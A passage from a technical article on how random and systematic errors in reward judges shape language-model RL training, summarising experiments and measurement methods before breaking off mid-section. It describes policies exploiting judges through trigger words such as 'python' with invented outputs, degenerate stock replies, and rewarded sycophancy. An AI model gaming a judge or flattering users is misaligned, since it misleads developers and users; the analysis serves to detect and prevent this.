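The size of an extreme error matters more than its effect on the average score. In the Great Wall example, the bonus for agreement raises the average score of reference responses by 0.01, while a bonus of 1 for a type of response that occurs once in a million raises it by only 0.000001. At β = 0.1, the common error still has the larger effect, with agreeing responses making up 23% of the optimized policy's responses and the rare type 2%. At β = 0.05, agreement reaches 45% and the rare type 99.8%.

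The distinction between random and directional error also becomes less clear. If a judge overscores one long response by a full point for no discernible reason, an auditor would call the error frozen noise, and training would probably never sample that exact response. If the error instead comes from a phrase that could appear in many responses, it is directional, even if the phrase is so rare that the auditor never sees it. The error in the PPO experiment is heavy-tailed, but it also rewards a trait that the policy can easily produce. Some training runs have likewise ended with policies that produce almost only stock outputs that the judge wrongly accepts.

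Directional error therefore still matters more than noise in these cases, but its average over ordinary responses is a poor measure of the danger. The danger depends on the largest bonus the judge gives to any pattern the policy can learn, and on how likely training is to reach that pattern.

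## What training runs with injected errors show

Training updates a policy in many small steps, and a consistent bonus adds up over those steps much faster than random error does. Several research groups have tested the consequences by adding known errors to an accurate judge and training policies on its scores. Most of their runs had no KL penalty, so they are a better test of the predicted direction of a shift than of its size.

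### How errors add up over a run

Suppose that a single number, the log-odds of agreement, controls how often the policy agrees with the user. After each scored response, a basic policy-gradient method changes this number in proportion to

(f − p) · (S − average score)

In the Great Wall example, the bonus contributes p(1 − p) · b, or 0.009, per response on average. The rest of the score is unrelated to the trait, so differences in quality also act as noise here. Quality and noise together have a standard deviation of 0.28, so each response adds a random contribution with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)) · 0.28, or 0.085. After N responses, the bonus has contributed 0.009 · N, while the random contributions partly cancel and typically add up to 0.085 · √N.

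| Scored responses N | Total from the bonus | Typical total from random variation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.085 | 0.1 |
| 90 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| 10,000 | 90 | 8.5 | 10.6 |

The learning rate multiplies both totals, so it doesn't affect their ratio. The table keeps the share of agreeing responses at 10%, but in a real run the share rises, so the bonus adds up faster until the KL penalty balances it.

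The 10,000 responses can come from 10,000 different prompts because the network uses the same parameters for all of them. An update that makes agreement more likely on the Great Wall question also makes it slightly more likely when a user gets the date of a battle wrong. The bonus favours agreement on both prompts, whereas a frozen error may favour "yes" on one and "no" on the other. The gap between the two answers' frozen errors has a standard deviation of 0.28 on a single yes-or-no question but only 0.009 when averaged over 1,000 questions, and the bonus is 11 times as large as the smaller figure. The errors don't cancel completely because a large network can also memorize answers to particular prompts.

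Developers often train in several rounds and use the policy from each round as the reference for the next. Every reset adds b/β to the log-odds of the trait, so after k rounds

log-odds = log(p / (1 − p)) + k · b/β

At β = 0.1, agreement rises from 10% to 23%, 45%, 69% and 86% over four rounds. A single round at β = 0.025 would have the same effect. In each round, the change in agreement adds at most 0.12 nats of KL divergence from that round's reference, but over all four it moves the policy 1.58 nats from the original. A developer who monitors only the divergence within each round would miss most of this movement.

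Frozen noise accumulates more slowly if the developer fits a new reward model to fresh comparisons each round. A response's errors then differ between rounds, and their sum over k rounds grows with √k. If the same reward model scores every round, the sum grows in proportion to k, and the noise cancels only across large groups of responses.

A similar calculation applies to individual updates. Rad and colleagues show that when an update maximizes the expected normalized score minus a KL penalty towards the current policy, it multiplies each response's probability by an exponential of its score. Without a penalty towards a fixed reference, a run of these updates is therefore like a long series of rounds with the reference reset after each one. The trait's odds keep growing until the run ends or every response has the trait.

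### Random flips change the speed of learning

*Rate or Fate?* describes how random pass/fail errors affect ordinary GRPO. Let w be the share of wrong responses to a prompt, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. The average change in w over time follows a law of motion:

dw/dt = −η · (J/σ) · [w(1 − w)]²

J is again 1 − FP − FN. One factor of w(1 − w) appears because training can compare correct and wrong responses only if it samples both. The other appears because a change in log-odds has little effect on a probability near 0 or 1.

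Everything on the right except J is positive, so wrong responses die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. If J is zero, the policy only drifts at random. The size of J affects the speed, and Rad and colleagues estimate that training with J = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training with a perfect judge. Learning is also slow when accuracy is low. With a perfect judge, accuracy rises about 127 times more slowly at 1% than at 50%.

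To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs. They flipped unit test results at random, set the KL penalty to zero and repeated each run five times. The table shows accuracy on new problems after 1,410 updates. Accuracy before training was 12.8%.

| J | False positives | False negatives | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
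| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction matches the prediction in every row. The collapse at J = −0.1 is more severe than expected for a J so close to zero. Rad and colleagues suspect that the failing models wrote longer responses, which the software cut off and scored as zero, lowering the effective J further.

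The experiment gives less support to the paper's other claim, that noise changes only the speed of training and not the final accuracy. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would catch up, as Rad and colleagues acknowledge. Their analysis also limits the claim to training without a KL penalty. With a penalty, the policy settles at an intermediate accuracy that depends on J, so noise lowers the final accuracy too.

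False positives did more damage than false negatives at the same J. Rad and colleagues link this to how fast errors disappear late in training, but in their formulas it is false negatives that slow this process. The share of wrong responses eventually falls in proportion to 1/t² without false negatives and 1/t with them. Early training explains the result better. At an accuracy of 12.8%, the ratio of J to the rewards' standard deviation σ is 1.56 when the judge rejects 70% of correct programs and 0.68 when it accepts 70% of wrong ones. The false positives make the rewards more variable, so GRPO's normalization leaves a smaller difference between correct and wrong programs.

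### Random and systematic errors on the same task

Random flips can't show what happens when a policy learns to trigger an error. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) compared random and directional errors on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these answers exactly, so the researchers could introduce errors and still measure true accuracy. They trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 updates with 256 responses each. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that normally has no KL penalty, and the paper gives no KL coefficient.

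| Error in the judge | Final accuracy, Qwen | Final accuracy, OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in the most common formula format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
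| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random flips mostly delayed learning, although OLMo was still 13.5 points behind when the judge had rejected half of its correct answers. Systematic false positives did far more damage. With the 10% tolerance, the judge was accepting nearly 100% of wrong answers after about 50 updates. Almost every response to a problem then earned the same reward, so training could no longer favor correct answers. Like a bonus given to every response, the error itself no longer changed the policy either.

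The two trigger words had different effects because the models associated them with different behaviour. With "Certainly", they added the word at the start and usually continued with sound arithmetic. With "python", they wrote code and then invented its output. In one example, the invented answer was −33.054, but the correct sum was 79.637. Accuracy also collapsed with "python" on OLMo3-32B, a larger model, and in repeated runs with three random seeds.

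Systematic false negatives were much less harmful. In the most extreme test, the judge rejected every answer in English, so nearly every correct response initially scored zero. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo padded its answers with repeated English words, which made the language detector misclassify them. Both then learned to do the sums, though later than with an accurate judge. A consistent error doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy, because the policy can often find a correct response that the judge accepts, but it can't do this if the judge rejects every answer in a subject area.

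The directional error still changed the models' behaviour, though, and a developer who wanted English answers would not have been satisfied with Chinese ones. False negatives are harmless only if the developer doesn't need the trait that the policy abandons.

The judge's error rate at the start of training poorly predicted the quality of the trained model. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers the judge accepted, so that it accepted only those above the true value or only those below it. This judge initially made fewer mistakes than one with a symmetric range, but it produced worse models, probably because they learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

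### Which triggers a policy learns to exploit

To find out which triggers cause a collapse, Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 60 three-word phrases, each of which occurred in 5% to 15% of the original model's responses. They used two measurements to predict the outcome. One was the phrase's initial frequency. The other was its conditional advantage, which measures whether responses with the phrase are better than average:

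C(t) = average of A* over responses that contain phrase t

A* is the reward that a response would get from an accurate judge, normalized as in GRPO. C(t) is positive if the phrase tends to appear in correct responses and negative if it tends to appear in wrong ones.

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
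| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

A phrase that appears in good responses becomes more common along with them, even if it is fairly rare at first. The judge then accepts everything, and accuracy levels off. A common phrase that appears in bad responses leads to collapse. With "reason step by", for example, the model repeated its instructions over and over without answering. A rarer phrase that appears in bad responses usually disappears before it does harm.

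Gupta and Joshi summarize the finding as the product of the conditional advantage and the initial frequency. Egashira and colleagues treat the two as separate factors, and their examples support this. From lowest to highest product, the four phrases have final accuracies of 2%, 89%, 72% and 68%, so accuracy does not consistently rise or fall with the product.

Frequency probably matters because the policy has to discover the trigger before it learns to answer correctly. In a group of four responses, "let me verify" appears at least once about 22% of the time and "reason step by" about 42% of the time. Early in training, a response with the trigger always earns 1, while other responses average about 0.2. Once 90% of the other responses are correct, a response with the trigger earns only 0.1 more on average, so training only weakly reinforces the trigger in a policy that has not yet adopted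 it.

The tilted optimum does not predict the collapse. At the start, 16% of OLMo's responses were correct and 13% contained "reason step by". As β approached zero, the tilted optimum would keep the responses that the judge accepts in their original proportions, so accuracy on a problem with these shares would be at least 56% instead of 2%. Part of the difference may come from training without a KL penalty. In Rad and colleagues' model of GRPO, the most common of several equally rewarded ways of answering eventually replaces the others. Repeating the instructions also earns a reward on every problem, so its updates add up across prompts, whereas the correct answer changes from problem to problem.

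The effect of a trigger word also depends on how often the judge rewards it. When the judge accepted wrong answers containing "python" only half the time, the models did not exploit the word, and accuracy rose almost as fast as with an accurate judge. When it accepted them 80% of the time, Qwen began to collapse but started to recover after about 100 updates.

Average reward explains the result at 50% better than the low conditional advantage Gupta and Joshi propose, because conditional advantage depends on true correctness, not on how often the judge rewards the trigger. The randomness in these rewards averages out like fresh noise, leaving a directional error of half the size. A wrong answer with the trigger gets 0.5 on average and a correct answer gets 1, so the trigger becomes a disadvantage once more than half of the other responses are correct. At 80% this happens much later, and the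 policy may adopt the trigger first.

A policy also can't exploit a trigger it never produces. The instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the error triggered by that word had no effect on it. When the judge accepted any response within a narrow range of lengths, the models rarely managed to target that range, and in most cases the error only delayed learning.

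These results come from one arithmetic task with triggers that the researchers chose. Other judges have had similar weaknesses without anyone planting them. Gupta and Joshi describe a run by Zhao and colleagues in which 94% of outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which the AI judge accepted as a correct answer. In an experiment by Li, Wu and Liu, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly onto empty responses. The runs differed only in random seed, so chance partly determined whether the policy found the judge's weakness.

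### When random noise does more than delay

The evidence that policies tolerate random errors is strong for some models and weak for others. Gupta and Joshi report in their survey that Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards on 40% of questions while training Qwen2.5-7B with PPO. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% without noise. The errors were frozen, meaning that a reversed question rewarded wrong answers every time, so the improvement suggests that what the policy learned from the other 60% of questions carried over. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of questions were reversed, although J was still 0.4. Gupta and Joshi don't say whether these runs had a KL penalty.

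The effect of flipped verdicts also depends on how they are distributed across groups. Plesner and colleagues, also cited in Gupta and Joshi's survey, found that flipping all the verdicts in up to 15% of groups lowered scores on programming tasks by less than 2 points, while flipping 10% of individual verdicts lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7 points. GRPO's normalization may explain the difference. If all eight responses in a group are correct, flipping every verdict leaves their rewards equal, so the group has no effect on training. If only one verdict is flipped, that response looks much worse than the others, and training makes the policy less likely to produce it.

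Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute the claim that training is robust to noise. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and no KL penalty, using answer keys that contained the model's own wrong answers. An earlier data set of this kind included many correct answers, and they removed 16.4% of it after checking. Training on the remaining wrong answers gave accuracies 8.5 to 10 points lower than training on correct ones, and about the same as rewarding any response that put its answer in the required format.

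On each question, the judge consistently rewards a mistake the model already tends to make, so these errors are not random flips. The model earned rewards 149% higher with the wrong answer keys than with the correct ones, and its responses became less varied. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop. Yet the model didn't collapse, even though every answer key was wrong. The wrong answers differ from question to question, so the model can't learn one that works everywhere. Skills such as formatting an answer, however, do transfer between questions. The damage was clearer when the model had several attempts at each problem. It then solved up to 6.1% fewer problems than before training.

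Training with answer keys made of random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 left accuracy 7 to 28 points below that of the untrained model. Correct and wrong responses both have almost no chance of matching such a key, so J is close to zero and the law of motion predicts no systematic change. But whole numbers in that range can match by luck, while fractions and algebraic expressions can't. Some of the apparent noise may therefore have been a directional error in favour of those whole numbers, with no KL penalty to limit it.

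Errors made by people can also make trained models less accurate. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from a data set for translating questions into database queries and found mistakes in 372 of them. Models trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. Their reported settings for these runs include no KL penalty.

El Mansouri and colleagues used a KL penalty, according to Gupta and Joshi, so their experiments are the closest to the regularized optimum. Independent flips reduced accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. Theory predicts that flips lower the endpoint when there is a penalty, but El Mansouri and colleagues also trained for a fixed number of epochs and left out clipping, a standard limit on the size of each update. Adding clipping back in a short test raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points,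 so the flips did not cause the whole loss.

Noise can also affect skills that the training did not target. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, Cai and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with uncorrected errors in its mathematics rewards, and its score on a set of science questions fell from 73.9% to 43.9%. The survey gives no KL setting for this run.

Gupta and Joshi reconcile most of the conflicting results by distinguishing between random flips, wrong answer keys and false positives that the policy can trigger. The exact losses are harder to compare because the studies differ in models, budgets and training settings.

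### Gains from random rewards

Shao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random, regardless of its answers, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Neither the tilted optimum nor the law of motion predicts this gain. Under fresh random rewards, every response has the same expected score, so the optimal policy with a KL penalty is the reference policy. The gain must therefore come from the training procedure or the test. Gupta and Joshi, who describe the experiment, don't say whether it used a KL penalty.

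Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping. PPO and GRPO generate responses with one version of the policy and then update it. Clipping stops rewards from pushing the probability of a token (a word or part of a word) further once it has changed by more than a set proportion, often 20%. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach the upper limit, because a 20% rise would take it above 1. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches the limit at 0.024, after which high rewards can't make it more likely but low ones can still make it less likely. Random rewards can therefore make common tokens more common at the expense of rare ones. On this account, clipping strengthened Qwen's existing tendency to reason in the style of computer code, which happened to suit the test.

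There are two other possible explanations for the gains. Training may have helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B recall answers to problems it had already seen. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B, so it had probably seen them before. Other researchers argue that the bias from clipping is too small to matter and that any sufficiently strong model can benefit from random rewards. The gains were small or negative for Llama and OLMo2, and they mostly disappeared for Qwen on problems from AIME 2025, a newer competition.

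Results in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) also suggest that random rewards are not a general substitute for correct ones. The paper compares the two at 12 checkpoints. With random rewards, performance improved in 28 of 96 results, declined in 59 and stayed the same in 9. With correct rewards, it improved in 22 of 24.

The dispute matters for other experiments on noise because, of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. If such a model improves under almost any reward, a test on an old benchmark can make a noisy judge look harmless. A run with purely random rewards is a useful comparison because it shows how much of the improvement does not depend on the judge's accuracy.

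### Biased rubrics and self-generated rewards

Open-ended tasks have no answer key, which makes directional errors harder to recognize. Wang and colleagues tested eight biases in a rubric judge. According to Gupta and Joshi, the policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 updates, but never the other two. The policies took longer to exploit traits that were less connected to the task. An audit would count both the exploited and the unexploited biases as directional, so knowing b is not enough to predict what a run of limited length will do.

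A judge's errors can also become more frequent as the policy changes. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy on medical questions with a weak rubric judge. Among the criteria that the judge newly credited during training, the share that the responses did not meet rose from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such trend, but even an accurate judge can't correct a rubric that rewards the wrong things. When other judges compared the responses without the rubric, they preferred the original model on 78% of prompts.

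Liu and colleagues found that policies exploited judges of every size that answered without reasoning first. Policies trained with judges that did reason first learned to write responses that the stronger judge used to measure true quality also overrated, and they won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative writing test. A second judge is a poor check if it shares the first one's biases. Gupta and Joshi's survey doesn't record KL settings for any of these rubric experiments.

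The policy and judge are most closely connected when a model generates its own rewards. In one common method, the model answers a question many times, and each response that matches the most common answer earns a reward. Suppose 60% of the responses to a question give the same wrong answer. With enough votes, this answer wins almost every time, so the model is consistently rewarded for the mistake. At β = 1, one round of training raises the wrong answer's share to 80%, and a second round with a reset reference policy raises it to 92%.

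Rewarding responses that match the majority answer can work at first. Zuo and colleagues found that only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were, because most wrong responses didn't match the wrong majority answer either. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. As the policy becomes more uniform, more of the wrong responses agree with each other, and this protection weakens. A study by He and colleagues tested several kinds of self-generated reward on larger training sets and found that all of them eventually led to collapse, even the most stable within about 1,000 updates. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from 80% to 48% in about 260 updates while the rewards kept rising. Gupta and Joshi's survey gives no KL settings for these experiments either.

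Average accuracy can hide the early damage. Lin and colleagues tracked individual problems during majority-vote training of three models. The models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7%. Their average accuracy still stayed the same or rose, because they became more consistent on problems they could already solve.

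## Measuring a judge's two errors and choosing a remedy

A developer can estimate both errors before training, with a few thousand calls to the judge. The developer first measures the fresh noise, then the bonus the judge gives each suspected trait, and finally how widely the judge's errors vary with and without that trait. Each remedy reduces only some of these errors, so the developer can also use the measurements to decide which remedy is worthwhile.

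### Fresh noise

Suppose the developer scores each of m responses k times, with the same prompt and settings that training will use. The variance of the fresh noise is then

σ̂² = average over responses of Σⱼ (Sⱼ − S̄)² / (k − 1)

where Sⱼ is the j-th score of a response and S̄ is that response's average score. For bell-curve noise, 100 responses with five scores each give the standard deviation to within about 3.5%.

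Many judges return only pass or fail, and their variance can be calculated from how often repeated calls agree. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had judges check each response against each criterion five times and averaged the agreement over the ten pairs of calls. If a judge passes a response with probability q, the variance of its verdict is q(1 − q), and two calls disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). The variance is therefore half the disagreement rate, so a judge whose calls agree 90% of the time has a variance of 0.05, or a standard deviation of 0.22.

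At a sampling temperature of zero, a judge almost always repeats its score, so this test finds hardly any noise. The judge can still be inaccurate, because it also repeats any error in its most likely score.

Frozen noise survives repeated scoring and looks like real variation in quality. To separate the two, the developer needs a trusted measure of quality, such as an answer key or careful human grading. Human graders also make errors, but two independent grades per response, T₁ and T₂, solve this problem:

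frozen error variance ≈ Cov(S̄ − T₁, S̄ − T₂) − σ̂²/k

The graders' own errors drop out of the covariance if they are unrelated to each other and to the judge's. The estimate still includes a small contribution from trait bonuses (0.0009 in the running example). Zhang and colleagues used a majority vote of three stronger models as their trusted labels, which is cheaper than human grading but hides any mistake those models share with the judge.

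### The bonus for a trait

To estimate b, the developer compares pairs of responses that are equally good but differ in the trait. The estimate b̂ is the average score difference over m pairs, and its standard error is s_d/√m, where s_d is the standard deviation of the differences. An 80% chance of detecting a bonus of size b at the usual 5% significance level requires

m = (1.96 + 0.84)² · s_d² / b²

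In the running example, each score has a noise variance of 0.04, so the difference between two scores has a variance of 0.08. Detecting b = 0.1 then takes 63 pairs.

| Comparison | Variance of one difference | Pairs needed to detect b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs, one score per response | 0.08 | 63 |
| Matched pairs, four scores per response, fresh noise | 0.02 | 16 |
| Matched pairs, four scores per response, frozen noise | 0.08 | 63 |
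| Unmatched responses, one score each | 0.16 | 126 |

If the noise is fresh each time the judge scores a pair, scoring 63 pairs once takes almost the same number of judge calls as scoring 16 pairs four times, so repeated scoring saves only the effort of writing pairs. One pair on each of many prompts is better than many pairs on a few prompts, because the bonus may vary by prompt. If the judge only compares responses, it takes about 100 comparisons to show that it prefers the agreeing response 64% of the time instead of 50%.

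Detecting a bonus takes much less data than predicting its effect. With 63 pairs and an estimate of 0.1, the 95% confidence interval for b runs from 0.03 to 0.17. At β = 0.1, this puts the predicted share of agreeing responses between 13% and 38%. About 770 pairs narrow the interval for b to 0.08–0.12 and the predicted share to 20–27%. At β = 0.025, 770 pairs leave a range of 73% to 93%, because the formula divides any error in b by β.

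Comparing unmatched responses adds variance and, more seriously, estimates b + d instead of b, where d is the real difference in quality. An editor can create matched pairs by adding the trait to a response and changing nothing else. This works for self-praise but not for agreement with a false claim, because agreeing makes the response worse.

For sycophancy, the developer can change the prompt instead. SycophancyEval, a set of test questions, has a neutral and a misleading version of each question. One question is whether muscle can turn into fat, and in the misleading version the user adds that they think it can. The same wrong answer agrees with the user only in the second version. Therefore

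b̂ = [S(wrong, misleading) − S(wrong, neutral)] − [S(correct, misleading) − S(correct, neutral)]

The second bracket removes any general effect of the added sentence on the judge's scores.

### Spread and upper tails

Even if average errors are equal, the judge can still favor the trait, because its share also rises when frozen errors vary more among responses that have it. Detecting a standard deviation of 0.25 in one group against 0.20 in the other takes about 160 responses per group if the developer knows each error. If only the scores are available, it takes about 510, because differences in quality make the difference in spread harder to detect. Averaging several judge calls per response before comparing the groups removes the fresh error, which doesn't affect the optimum of training.

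Two groups can also have the same standard deviation but different upper tails. The developer can compare the 95th percentiles of the scores, or directly estimate m₁ and m₀, the averages of exp(S/β) with and without the trait. Shapira and colleagues made this comparison for values of β from 1 down to 0.01. They subtracted each prompt's average score but left the scale unchanged so that β would mean the same thing on every prompt.

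Estimates of m₁ and m₀ quickly become unreliable as β falls. With the running example's bell-shaped scores and 64 responses per group, each average has a relative standard error of 32% at β = 0.2. At β = 0.1, the standard error is nearly seven times the average. Estimates are somewhat more reliable with capped scores, but a developer should distrust any estimate in which one or two responses supply most of the total.

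### What these tests miss

The procedure tests only traits that somebody has thought of. Testing many traits also produces false alarms. With 12 independent tests at the 5% level, a judge with no bias fails at least one 46% of the time.

A developer can look for unsuspected traits that the judge favors by comparing the highest-scoring of 256 responses with random ones. Any visible difference is either better quality or a trait to check in the next matched test. A developer with trusted grades can instead sort responses by how much the judge overscored them and read the worst cases. Neither method will find a trait that the reference policy almost never produces.

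A judge's error rates can also change as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that, without an answer key, rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. They recommend measuring error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

### A worked case: agreement and correction

Shapira and colleagues applied part of this procedure to sycophancy. For each SycophancyEval prompt, they generated 64 responses under an instruction to support the user's view and 64 under an instruction to put factual accuracy first. Three open reward models, with 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, scored all 128 responses.

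Responses that agreed with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The rate was similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones were no better. The rate was slightly higher when the user challenged a previous answer with "Are you sure?" than when the user suggested an answer.

These figures can understate how often the reward models are biased toward agreement, because a gap is positive only when the bonus for agreement exceeds the loss in quality from agreeing with a false claim. A reward model could overscore agreement on every prompt and still have a positive gap on only a third of them.

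Other features of the experiment could push the figure up. The two instructions may have produced different styles as well as different answers. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have given higher scores to an encouraging tone, and they did not control for length either. One of their example prompts asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, and one of their templates has the user suggest the correct answer, so agreeing in those cases is not a mistake.

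The measured gap also has sampling error. With the spread of scores in the running example, 64 responses per group give the gap a standard error of 0.05, so a test on a single prompt would detect a true gap of 0.1 only about half the time. If the two groups had equal true average scores, the measured gap would still be positive on half of the prompts by chance.

The researchers then tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. They divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-n sampling with a model that had not written any of the 128 responses. Sycophancy rose with n on prompts with a positive gap and fell on prompts with a negative one. The gap was measured on responses written to instructions, but its sign also predicted the trend in responses that another model wrote without such instructions. The test covers only the direction of the change. The same reward model also measured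 the gap and selected the responses, so a preference for an encouraging tone could have contributed to both results.

A PPO-trained version of the model was also more sycophantic across all prompts combined than the version before that training. The sign of the gap alone doesn't explain this, because most prompts had a negative gap. The positive gaps may have been larger or occurred where the model was less certain. Updates that made agreement more likely on some prompts may also have made it more likely on others. Balanced groups of 64 can't settle the question because they don't show how often the model normally agrees. Measuring that requires a separate sample of ordinary responses.

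### Remedies and the errors they reduce

| Remedy | Fresh noise | Frozen noise | Directional error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated scoring | Reduces it | No effect | No effect |
| Panel of judges | Reduces it | Reduces the part that members don't share | Averages the members' biases |
| Random answer order | Adds a little | Adds a little if the order is fixed for each pair | Removes a preference for a position |
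| Trait penalty | No effect | No effect | Offsets one known trait |

When a judge gives its rating as a single digit without reasoning first, the developer can replace repeated scoring with one call by reading the probability of each digit and calculating the expected rating. The result is nearly the same as the average of a very large number of sampled ratings.

A finer scale can also help, even when it doesn't make the judge more accurate. Zhang and colleagues compared pass/fail verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 as rewards for two small models. Repeated ratings agreed with each other more often than repeated verdicts did in seven of eight settings, and fewer responses tied. With the stronger of two judges, ratings produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons, although they matched the trusted labels less often than pass/fail verdicts did. With the weaker judge, ratings produced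 the better policy in only three of eight.

### Panels and correlated errors

Replacing one judge with a panel reduces frozen noise only if the members make different mistakes. Suppose that K judges have errors with the same variance σ², and that any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average contains K variances and K(K − 1) covariances:

Var(ε̄) = (K · σ² + K(K − 1) · ρσ²) / K² = σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

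As K grows, the second term approaches zero but ρσ² remains. The panel's average score has the same variance as the average of K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent judges, a number that never exceeds 1/ρ.

Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Kohli in which nine leading models carried only about two effective votes. In this formula, that corresponds to a correlation of 0.44, at which even an unlimited number of judges would provide only 2.3 effective votes. If the noise in the running example had this correlation, nine judges would reduce its standard deviation from 0.20 to 0.14. Best-of-16 sampling would then improve quality by 0.29 points, compared with 0.25 for one judge and 0.34 for nine independent judges. In Kohli's study, better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. Another method did better, but neither approach has been tried as a training reward.

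A panel's bonus for a trait is the average of its members' bonuses. Opposite biases cancel, but if every member adds 0.1 for agreement, the panel adds 0.1 too.

The evidence from training is mixed. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical questions separately with each of five judges, using the same rubrics. Its score on the medical test HealthBench rose from 0.257 to between 0.296 and 0.339, depending on the judge. Averaging the ratings of two judges that had produced 0.296 and 0.338 on their own gave 0.307, a worse result than using the stronger judge alone.

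The average improved to 0.347 when training ignored responses on which the two judges strongly disagreed. Each such response, about 5% of the total, received the average reward of the others in its GRPO group, so it didn't affect the update. This method misses errors that both judges make, because it relies on their disagreement.

The best result, 0.364, came from a different pair of judges, with extra weight for the more confident rating. GPT-4o-mini, one of the pair, also graded the test, so some of the gain could come from a shared bias. On science questions with fixed answers, the best panel scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406.

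*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* gives the clearest example of an error that using a panel of judges doesn't remove. The researchers trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know", using GRPO with a KL coefficient of 0.2. The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected answer and 0.5 for "I don't know".

Of the 750 training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state, such as Yugoslavia. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models, answered 12 of these correctly. A strict judge, which accepted only about a third of all answers, rejected 11 of those 12. After training, the model refused to answer 98% of the 187 other former-state capital questions it had answered correctly before. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it answered 94% of the refused questions correctly, so training had not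 erased this knowledge.

To confirm the cause, the researchers copied another strict judge's verdicts and changed only those on the 12 answers. The model refused to name 31% of the capitals it had known when none of the 12 answers were rejected, 85% when four were rejected, and 97% when all 12 were.

Panels didn't help because the judges tended to reject the same correct answers. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76–88% of cases. A majority vote of five judges rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 training answers, and the two trained models refused to name 85% and 95% of the capitals they had named correctly before training.

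The same experiments show how little frozen noise carries over to new questions. One artificial judge accepted a fixed, arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. After training, it accepted about 84% of the model's wrong answers to the training questions, because the model had learned which wrong answers the judge accepted. On new questions, it accepted 35–36%, about the rate expected by chance.

Overall accuracy and refusal rates did not reveal the lost category, so the researchers recommend counting how many answers the judge rejects for each kind of question, using answers that the untrained model gives consistently or that someone has checked.

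They also replaced the judge with the untrained model's own majority answer. If at least 20 of 32 samples agreed on an answer, it became the key. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. On average, this scored within 0.2 points out of 100 of training with real answer keys, and the models refused only 9% and 11% of the questions about former-state capitals. The method did worse where a model was confidently wrong, so the threshold of 20 needs checking against some labelled answers.

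### Randomizing the order of answers

Judges that compare two responses often favour one position. Suppose a judge adds 1 to the log-odds that the first response wins, so the first of two equally good responses wins 73% of the time. If the developer always puts the longer response first, the reward model learns a directional error in favour of length. Randomizing the order makes position unrelated to length, so each of two equally good responses wins half of its comparisons.

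Randomizing the order of the two responses turns the judge's position preference into noise, which makes real differences look smaller. A response that should win with log-odds of 1 wins 69% of the time instead of 73%, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.80 instead of 1. Judging each pair in both orders takes twice as many judgments but balances the preference within every pair. Randomization works because the developer chooses the position. It can't correct a bias towards length or agreement, because those are properties of the response itself.

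### The smallest trait penalty

A developer who can detect a trait can subtract a penalty λ from the score of every response that has it. At the tilted optimum, this multiplies the trait's odds by exp(−λ/β):

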